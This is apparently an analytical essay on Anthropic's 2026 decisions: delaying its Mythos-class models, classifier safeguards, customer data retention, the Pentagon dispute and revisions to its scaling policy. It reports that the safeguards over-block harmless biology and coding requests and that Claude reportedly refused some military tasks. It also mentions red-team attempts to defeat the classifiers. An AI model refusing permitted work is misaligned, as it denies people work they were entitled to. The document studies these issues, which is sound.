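Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He listed the delay among nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially.

Outsiders can estimate that lead only roughly. OpenAI confirmed in September that its model Astra had critical hacking abilities, seven months after Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models. If Anthropic's lead in hacking was seven months, more than half of it had passed before the public could buy Fable 5. The true lead may have been shorter, since OpenAI had Astra for some time before September.

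Competitors also released ordinary improvements while Anthropic waited. DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* shows GPT-5.4, OpenAI's leading model in April, trailing Mythos Preview by more than ten points on several coding and mathematics tests. By June OpenAI was selling GPT-5.5. Fable 5 still impressed its first users. One newsletter called it "the best coding model in the world" during its three days on sale, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

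In October Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, Constantin reports. Anthropic has political reasons to stress Chinese progress, because it argues that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. But if the claim is right, defenders had only about six months from the start of Glasswing before a company outside the programme nearly caught up with Mythos. In June Anthropic had expected many other companies to reach that level in 6 to 12 months.

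The lost revenue is harder to estimate. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, which averages $2.7 billion a month, or about $10.9 billion over four months. If selling the model from February would have raised revenue by 10%, the delay cost about $1.1 billion; at 30%, it cost about $3.3 billion. These percentages are guesses, but the true figure is probably towards the lower end, for two reasons. Any developer needs some weeks to test a new model, so Anthropic could not have sold this one throughout February. Anthropic was also short of computing power. When it launched Fable 5 in June, it included the model in its subscription plans for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay extra until it had more capacity. Selling Fable in March might only have taken chips away from customers using Opus.

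But Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, so a customer who chose a competitor in April could have cost the company far more than four months of fees.

Glasswing's direct cost was small by comparison. Anthropic promised partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Together these sums equal about 0.6% of its revenue for the half-year, and providing the free use cost Anthropic less than the list price.

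### What Anthropic gained

The restricted release drew worldwide attention to Anthropic from governments and financial institutions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026). Fortune suggested in April that calling a model too powerful to release could benefit a company preparing to sell shares. At the time, investors valued Anthropic at around $380 billion. By early June, after a $65 billion funding round, they valued it at nearly $1 trillion, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* (2026). Mythos may have contributed to that rise, but revenue more than doubled between the first and second quarters, which would have excited investors anyway.

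Glasswing also introduced Anthropic's strongest model to the security teams of about 200 organisations. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already sold Claude through their cloud services, but the utilities and hospitals that joined in June were more likely to be new business. Partners that used up their free credits could continue at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Anthropic also launched Claude Security, a product that uses its public models to scan a company's code. Within three weeks, customers had used it to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Companies will pay for this kind of safety because it protects their own software.

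Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. In its announcement, Anthropic described this as less than half the price of Mythos Preview. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) found that Fable cost twice as much as Claude Opus 4.8, previously the best Claude model on general sale. The Decoder also reported that the price had doubled.

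Buyers were probably paying this premium for the model's ability, and there is no sign that they were rewarding Anthropic's caution. The payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to make a change across 50 million lines of code in one day, which it thought would have taken a team more than two months by hand. A company with a job like that would pay double regardless of how long Anthropic had spent on safeguards.

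The premium also shrank quickly. Anthropic soon launched Claude Opus 5, which was cheaper to run than Fable 5 and better at many tasks, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that in September the company kept Fable's base price but charged 75% less for text the model had already processed. The current version, Fable 5.2, costs $8 and $40.

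### Was the warning marketing?

Some researchers had called OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 a publicity stunt, and the security expert Bruce Schneier made a similar charge against Anthropic. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complained that journalists had repeated the company's claims uncritically. He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and thought it strange that maintainers had fixed almost none of those it had found. He also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked people to trust it.

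The timing also invites suspicion. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed for a share sale, expanded Glasswing the next day and released Fable 5 a week after that. In those seven days it went from having no adequate safeguards to having some that it called "robust enough for a general release". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also remarked on how quickly the company had changed its position since April.

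The events of that week have a less cynical explanation. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before the launch, so the work must have been well advanced by 2 June. It had also written that the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise. The safeguards it released were strong but imprecise, and it admitted that they would block many harmless requests. The share sale may have made Anthropic more willing to accept that compromise, but this would show that it was impatient to sell the model, not that its original warning was false.

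There is also outside evidence that Mythos was dangerous. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks from beginning to end. On ExploitBench, a test of turning flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview scored 69% and Opus 4.8 scored 40%, according to The Decoder. Anthropic supported ExploitBench's development and made both models, so the scores are better evidence that Mythos was a large step for Anthropic than that it beat every competitor. But Schneier didn't have the withheld data either, as one of his readers pointed out, so he couldn't be sure that Anthropic's claim was untrue.

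The small number of repairs is weak evidence that Anthropic exaggerated. Software companies usually give maintainers 90 days before publishing a flaw, and most of that time remained when Anthropic issued its figures. The same custom explains much of the secrecy, because a detailed description of an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Anthropic may therefore have been sincere but unconvincing, because nobody outside the company could check the alarming totals it published.

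Outside researchers could settle part of the dispute by giving Mythos Preview and its competitors from April 2026 the same code, tools and budget, and counting the serious flaws each model found. If GPT-5.4 found nearly as many as Mythos Preview, Anthropic exaggerated, whether or not it meant to. Anthropic also made some of its claims checkable in April by publishing cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, for many flaws it could not yet describe. When it releases the descriptions, anyone can confirm that they match the hashes and judge how serious the flaws were.

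Those tests would show whether the warning was accurate, but not why Anthropic gave it. To learn that, researchers would need the company's records from February to April, which could show whether its safety staff asked for the delay before anyone discussed the publicity, and whether it had enough chips to sell the model widely. If it didn't, Anthropic lost few sales by waiting, and the warning made a chip shortage look like a safety decision.

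The warning may also have contributed to the government's order in June. The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Officials who had heard for two months how dangerous Mythos was may have been quicker to act on a minor finding. Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that similar restrictions could return, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

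### Blocked biologists and programmers

Fable 5's main safeguard is an expanded set of Anthropic's classifiers, which flag requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying Claude's abilities into another model. When a classifier flags a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is notified. A weaker answer is more useful to customers than a refusal. The safeguards seem to work. More than 1,000 hours of attempts in a public contest produced no universal way to defeat them, although the AI Security Institute made some progress towards one.

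Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would catch more of the dangerous ones. The classifiers treated most questions about biology and chemistry as off limits, partly because the same skills can help design a gene therapy or a dangerous virus. Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but some users could be affected far more than others. If biologists and security engineers accounted for 4% of sessions and the classifiers interrupted every one of them, the average would still be below 5%. A drug company would then pay double for the model and often have its questions sent to the cheaper one, while a law firm would notice no difference.

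The government's order made this worse. Before restoring Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked routine coding and debugging more often. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that users complained that Fable blocked basic questions about biology and had become more restrictive about code. Most of Anthropic's customers seem to pay for coding, so restricting it further was expensive.

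Amodei wrote that biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's safeguards are and that competitors sometimes use this strictness as a selling point against the company. He also said that Anthropic had blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. The public benefits from that protection, but a drug company can get its questions answered sooner by switching to another supplier.

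Anthropic has tried to win back these customers by checking who they are. Security professionals and biologists can apply for versions with fewer limits, and since October the security programme has had three levels of access. Anthropic has also made the biology classifiers more precise. But Fable 5.2 still sends many questions about biology and security to weaker models, and a researcher who has to apply for access may find it easier to use a competitor's product.

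### Keeping customers' data for 30 days

Some attackers split their work into many requests that each look innocent. To spot them, Anthropic decided in June to keep everything that business customers sent to Mythos-class models, and the models' answers, for 30 days. It promised not to train new models on this data. Consumers noticed no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations, but many businesses had contracts under which it stored none of their data.

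Anthropic predicted that its data retention rule would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Competitors didn't follow, and in August OpenAI offered business customers its best models with no data retention, as Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of Fable, and banks, health care companies and law firms couldn't adopt it under their privacy rules, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The rule was meant to protect outsiders, but it was driving away the kind of customer that, by Salesforce's account, had preferred Claude for its security.

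The prospectus also discusses the retention problem, as thezvi notes. Anthropic had already relaxed its position before filing, in September, when it let eligible customers use Fable with no data retention while it built a replacement with the help of more than 100 customers.

An early version of the replacement arrived on 23 November. Customers keep 30 days of data on their own cloud service and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data from time to time for signs of a sophisticated attack. If it finds any, the customer gets an alert with the details, and Anthropic learns only that there was an alert. Metz reports that Anthropic expects the extra storage fees to be "immaterial".

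The new system is a much smaller burden on honest customers, and Anthropic might not have built it without pressure from OpenAI. It should work well if a criminal steals a bank's account, because the bank will want to stop the attack. It looks weaker if the customer is the attacker, because the customer receives the evidence and decides what to do about it. There is also a gap while customers wait for the system, because those who qualify can use Fable 5.2 without the 30-day storage or the scans.

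## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon stopped buying Claude and barred its contractors from using it in their military work. Anthropic's limits mostly protected people who would never buy Claude, and the company lost a customer by keeping them.

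### The demand and the refusal

In July 2025, the Pentagon announced a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The military was already using Claude by then. Amodei (2026) wrote in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had been the first developer to put advanced models on the government's classified networks. Officials used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and simulation.

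In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 27 February to accept, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails* reports that Hegseth threatened to stop using Claude and to punish the company under national security powers. He also proposed using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. Amodei refused on 26 February, the same month Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy.

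### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't veto lawful uses of what it sells, because Congress and the courts already set limits on the military and software companies aren't elected. It also denied wanting either use that Anthropic had ruled out. According to DW, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal and that the military didn't want weapons that operate without human involvement.

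If that is true, Anthropic's limits would have hindered the Pentagon little in ordinary cases, but it would still matter who decided the doubtful ones. For example, some missile defences can fire before a person has time to approve each shot, and people could disagree about whether they are fully autonomous. The Pentagon didn't want to settle such questions with a supplier, or to discover during an operation that the software would not carry out a task.

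The two sides also describe the limits differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic had written in March that its only concerns were the two exceptions. In June Amodei told Bloomberg that the company didn't know whether Claude had been used in connection with an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, but that such use wouldn't have broken its limits. His answer suggests Anthropic's limits left the military far more freedom than Michael described.

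Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was partly about the quality of its product. Amodei wrote that the best AI systems were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", as Fortune (2026) reports. Nobody can undo a shot at the wrong target, whereas a lawyer can catch an error in Claude's summary of a contract. The Pentagon could answer that it has had its own policy on autonomous weapons since 2012 and can test a model's reliability itself.

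His objection to surveillance was different, because a more reliable model would only make surveillance more effective. He argued that the law had not caught up with what AI can do. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) gives an example of what the law already permits in practice. In 2021 the Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator that it bought phone location data from commercial suppliers. Over the previous two and a half years, its analysts had looked up Americans' movements in that data for five investigations, and they had not asked a court for a warrant.

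Such searches used to be limited by the number of people available to do them. Alex Randall, a researcher at the Center for Humane Technology, points out that East Germany's secret police kept files on a third of the population but never had enough officers to read them. AI could read them all, so a contract that allows "any lawful use" might allow surveillance on a scale that lawmakers never considered.

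The weakness of this argument is that Anthropic's terms couldn't close the gap in the law. Congress could close it for everyone, but Anthropic could only withhold its own model, and the Pentagon had other suppliers.

### The supply-chain designation

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for businesses tied to foreign adversaries. Within hours OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, without the constraints Anthropic had sought. The Pentagon had already chosen Grok for use on its networks.

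Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The designation's potential harm to Anthropic depended on what it barred contractors from doing. Hegseth's announcement required them to cut all commercial ties with the company, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Anthropic replied that the law let him restrict only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. Under that interpretation, an aircraft manufacturer could still use Claude to design airliners, but not fighters. Hegseth's broader ban might have forced Amazon, Google and Microsoft to choose between working for the military and selling Claude, and Anthropic could have lost its main sales channels.

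### Conflicting court rulings

The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation temporarily in March and permanently on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the company's right to free speech. One piece of evidence was a Pentagon memo that raised Anthropic's risk level because of the company's dealings with the press. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that Lin also thought it inconsistent for Hegseth to propose compelling Anthropic to supply its technology days before he called the company a danger. But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so the ruling didn't entitle Anthropic to its old contract.

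The second case concerned the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised and necessary.

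According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military's version of Claude after delivery. The court still upheld the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, finding it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited tasks that Claude had reportedly refused, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

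This reasoning could affect other developers, because most train their models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor’s honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

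The government opposed Anthropic's rehearing request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Unless it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the department. The appeals ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the federal government.

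### What Anthropic lost

The Pentagon contract was a small part of Anthropic's business. In February the company's annualised revenue was about $14 billion, according to Particle News. Even if the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million in one year, that would have been only

$$\frac{\$0.2\text{ billion}}{\$14\text{ billion}} \approx 1.4\%$$

of revenue. By the third quarter Anthropic was taking in that amount in little more than a day.

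The military kept using Anthropic's models after the talks collapsed, including to support operations in the Iran war. By mid-June it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows to other models, according to Fortune (2026), and in September it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. The months it took to replace Claude suggest that the Pentagon found it useful, and Anthropic might later have won larger military contracts without the dispute.

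Losses from other customers could be much larger, but there is less evidence about them. Hayes (2026), in *Anthropic's Pentagon Standoff Threatens IPO Momentum, Wall Street Warns*, predicted in March that the designation could derail Claude's adoption by businesses. According to TechRadar, Anthropic warned that the designation could cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damage its reputation. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that this is the company's own estimate and that no court has awarded it damages. Anthropic also has a reason to make its losses look large, because it is suing over the designation.

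A loss of $2 billion would equal about 6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The company could survive it, but it would be ten times the maximum value of the Pentagon contract.

The dispute also led 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., to abandon a planned investment of hundreds of millions of dollars in Anthropic. Other investors put in far more than that in the $65 billion funding round a few months later.

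### What Anthropic may have gained

The refusal brought Anthropic publicity among consumers, and at the end of February Claude became the top free app in Apple's US App Store. The ranking measures current downloads, not how many users will keep the app or pay for it. Claude still has far fewer users than ChatGPT, so the publicity didn't make it a serious rival among the general public.

Consumers also account for a limited share of Anthropic's revenue. Revenue that didn't depend on usage came to about $3.3 billion in the first half of 2026. That is a rough upper limit on consumer subscription revenue, since it probably includes business subscriptions too. Assuming, as a guess, that a tenth of it came from people who signed up because of the dispute, Anthropic gained about $330 million. That would exceed the value of the Pentagon contract but fall far short of the billions Anthropic said it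 could lose.

The refusal may also have helped Anthropic recruit. More than 100 Google employees signed a letter asking their company's chief scientist for similar limits on the military's use of Gemini. Anthropic's position evidently appealed to some of the people it competes to hire, though people who sign a letter may not be willing to change jobs.

Anthropic's total revenue grew after the dispute, from $4.73 billion in the first quarter to $16.8 billion in the third, but the dispute didn't necessarily cause that growth. Claude Code had been driving sales since 2025, and existing customers were using Claude far more than a year earlier.

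The growth also doesn't show that the dispute did no harm. If the dispute cost Anthropic $1 billion in second-quarter sales, revenue without it would have been $12.5 billion instead of $11.5 billion, and growth would have been 164% instead of 143%. Nobody could detect that loss from the totals alone. A more informative test would compare defence contractors' spending on Claude before and after February with that of similar companies that do no military work.

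### Political risk in the prospectus

A government that objects to a supplier's terms can stop buying, as any customer can, but it can also make it harder for the supplier to sell to others. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the February orders might cause "material revenue losses or business disruptions", Reuters reports. It also disclosed that keeping its two limits had already cost it revenue.

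Anthropic expects some of the harm to continue even if it wins in court. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), the company warned of "significant reputational harm" and said customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. Even a bank that disagrees with the Pentagon might worry that the government could suddenly make its supplier unavailable, as happened with Fable 5 in June.

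Anthropic linked these dangers to its public views on AI safety and regulation, which it said could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company might face investigations, selective enforcement of rules, or worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions for its staff. It also listed an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer protection law. It still expects to keep speaking out on AI policy.

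Companies have to list risks in a prospectus, so the warnings don't show how likely retaliation is. But some of what Anthropic described had already happened, and Lin had ruled that part of it was illegal retaliation.

The dispute with the Pentagon didn't stop investors from buying Anthropic's shares. In June Axios suggested that some investors might value the company less because of its legal duty to consider the public benefit, particularly if that duty drew attention again, as it arguably had during the dispute. In November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing, the most any company had raised in one. It sold the shares at $83, and they closed the first day at $97.17.

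The next morning, Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Before the market opened, the shares were trading around $87.63, about 10% below the previous day's close. The shares had already fallen on the first day from an opening price of $111.50, so his remarks can't explain the whole decline.

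## Anthropic's safety promises before and after its share sale

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop building more powerful models whenever it couldn't make them safe enough. By the time it sold shares to the public in November 2026, that promise depended mostly on what its competitors did. Over the same three years, the company also adopted several safeguards that cost it money and lost it customers.

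### The promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that September. The policy dealt only with catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't follow the safety procedures for the numbered danger level its models had reached. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's response to proposals from the British government, called this commitment perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

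Anthropic also said it would judge its models as if competitors' language models didn't exist, to avoid a "race to the bottom". A footnote explained that a catastrophic risk from someone else's model "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one.

The policy had an escape clause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, the first version let Anthropic loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened the clause to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

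Many people still thought the promise was binding. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong essay, recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the RSP tied the company to the mast like Ulysses. Holden Karnofsky wrote the essay and led the work on the policy's third version. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, but accepted that the company was responsible for the impression that it couldn't.

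### Two revisions in 2025

In 2023 Anthropic had also promised to define the tests for level 4 before it trained a level 3 model. It dropped this promise in March 2025, explaining that dangerous abilities don't fall neatly into levels, and replaced it with a commitment to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards. The changelog in the policy document records the decision, but on its web page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) describes the new commitment without mentioning the original promise.

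In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its level 3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. The company argued that few employees could do this, and that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards. The same month it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 protections.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the company for releasing Opus 4 without the level 4 tests it had once promised. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that Anthropic followed a defined process for changing it. The missing tests mattered because they were meant to settle, before the company had a finished product to sell, what would make it stop. But Anthropic was also cautious in applying level 3 protections to Opus 4. It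 hadn't established that the model needed them, but couldn't rule out the danger.

### What replaced the pause

Anthropic published version 3 of the policy on 24 February 2026, the day Pete Hegseth gave Dario Amodei his deadline in the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the July edition of this version, separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally. Its remaining promises to delay a model apply in two situations:

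- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
- Every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then delay until its own protection is at least as good.

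If a single competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

Roughly speaking, a highly capable model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. If better algorithms and more computing power normally produce a ninefold improvement in a year, the doubled pace would produce an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). NPR reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping the company's researchers.

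Suppose Anthropic finishes a highly capable model in March and needs until September to show that it is safe. Under the 2023 promise, it would wait until September. Under version 3, it could stop waiting in June if a competitor caught up then. If a competitor with weak safeguards were already close in March, the policy wouldn't require Anthropic to wait at all. The company says it would still "strongly consider" pausing in such cases.

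### The reasons and the criticism

Anthropic defends the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if it stopped training models while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet. Futurism reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

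In its announcement of version 3, Anthropic (2026) gave practical reasons too. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. With such ambiguous results, it had a weak case for persuading governments and competitors to act. One company might also be unable to implement some future safeguards alone. The think tank RAND had described its strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

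The collective action argument is close to the one Anthropic rejected in its 2023 footnote. The new policy also resembles OpenAI's, which lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor is careless. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it might lower if competitors didn't match them. It now starts from weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

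Williams and Freund were unhappy with the change at first. They argue that a pause would have been a convincing warning to the world, whereas a report admitting that the risk is too high would attract much less attention. They also worry that other companies will use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own policies. But they came to see advantages in the change. The old policy had given Anthropic a reason to deny that a model was dangerous, because admitting it could force the company to stop. The new one requires regular reports on the overall risk from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments, but would rather it did so openly than silently.

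Anthropic kept its level 3 protections, which it had found it could provide "at reasonable costs", but withdrew the promise that could have made it lose its position in the race. An economist would expect this from a company under competitive pressure, even if its managers sincerely care about safety.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

Eight months later, in October 2026, a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked, causing a backlash. Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, was dissatisfied with the company's response and listed nine things that made him doubt its commitment to safety. Amodei answered on X on 21 October. The table is based on thezvi's summary of the exchange.

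| Calvin's objection | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team to design Anthropic's own chips | Ordinary business |
| Deals for $500 billion of computing power | Ordinary business |
| Claude "leads" 26% of AI development tasks | Ordinary business |
| Huge use of computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business |
| Version 3 of the RSP | Needed for flexibility |
| A weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on models used internally | Needed for flexibility |
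| A letter to Congress blaming Claude's hacking incidents on a misconfiguration, which Anthropic later walked back | Could have handled it better |
| The comment "you can't do safety from second place" | Could have handled it better |
| The draft bill, which would override much of state law | Could have handled it better |

Amodei added that the first four items came before the call to pace AI development. He took responsibility for the last three, though thezvi thinks Amodei regards some mistakes as unavoidable.

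He then listed nine decisions from the past year that he said had made AI safer at Anthropic's expense. In his view they "far outweigh" Calvin's list.

| Amodei's decision | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law | Anthropic's support, but not what it cost |
| Strict safeguards on biology | The cost of running them, but not the lost sales |
| Holding back Mythos-class models | The dates, but not the lost sales |
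| An essay asking for government power to block releases | The essay and the attacks on it |
| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | The lost contract, but not most of the other losses |
| Supporting limits on chip exports to China | Anthropic's position, but not the damage to its partnerships |
| Refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control | The rule, but not the lost sales |
| Publishing long reports on risk | The reports, but not the staff time |
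| Giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund | The stock's market value |

Only a few of these costs come with a number. Amodei has written that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026). The same article gives Anthropic's projected revenue for 2025 as $4.5 billion and its gross margin as 40%, so serving customers cost about 60% of revenue. If all of that went on running models, and every model bore the full 5%, the classifiers cost

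$$0.05 \times 0.60 \times \$4.5\text{ billion} = \$135\text{ million}.$$

That is 3% of revenue, and the true figure was probably lower because Anthropic introduced these classifiers only mid-year. The estimate leaves out biologists who chose a competitor's product, and nobody outside the company knows how many did.

The gift of stock is the largest item that outsiders can value. At Anthropic's market value after its first day of trading, 5% was worth about $88 billion. But shareholders bear this cost, because each owns a smaller part of the company. A fund for the public benefit also doesn't necessarily make AI safer.

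Some of the other decisions may also have helped Anthropic commercially. SB 53 makes other developers publish safety plans like those Anthropic already had, and limits on chip exports hold back its Chinese competitors. Amodei acknowledged that a critic could find a selfish motive for each decision. Thezvi doesn't think any of the decisions was a scheme and agrees that their costs were substantial, but suspects that other legitimate considerations forced several of them.

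One of Amodei's examples is hard to reconcile with Calvin's list. In June Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block the release of a dangerous model. Calvin complained that the draft bill seemed to set "an enormously high bar" for the government to do this.

The two lists also measure different things. Calvin was asking whether Anthropic is making the race more dangerous, and Amodei answered mostly with what the company had given up. A developer could lose billions by turning away biologists and still bring dangerous AI closer. Amodei's answer is the race to the top, which he thinks works far better when the company practising it is at the frontier. If so, the chips and the computing deals are part of the safety strategy. Eleven other companies have adopted policies like the RSP, which is some evidence that they follow Anthropic's example. But if they do, they may also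 copy version 3 of the RSP.

### How much goes to safety

Investors can't tell from Anthropic's prospectus how much the company spends on safety. A September draft gave no figure, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, though in it Anthropic called the work "resource-intensive" and explained that it has to divide limited funds among computing power, expensive staff and safety. The only number is from a separate disclosure, in which Anthropic reported that safety got about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July.

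Anthropic therefore used nearly 16 hours of computing on other research for every hour on safety research. Safety's share of the company's total computing must be even smaller, unless much of the computing that serves customers also counts as safety work. The figure also depends on whether Anthropic counts training as safety research when it also improves the product.

OpenAI once promised its Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had at the time. But in Gan's numerical example of the AI race, where companies start with a safety share close to Anthropic's, raising that share helps much less than slowing down. On that reasoning, Anthropic's speed matters more than its 6% safety share.

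The 6% also leaves out delays, such as Anthropic's decision to put off training a new model because of security concerns. If a delay like that makes the model late to market, it may cost more money than a year of safety research.

### Who controls Anthropic

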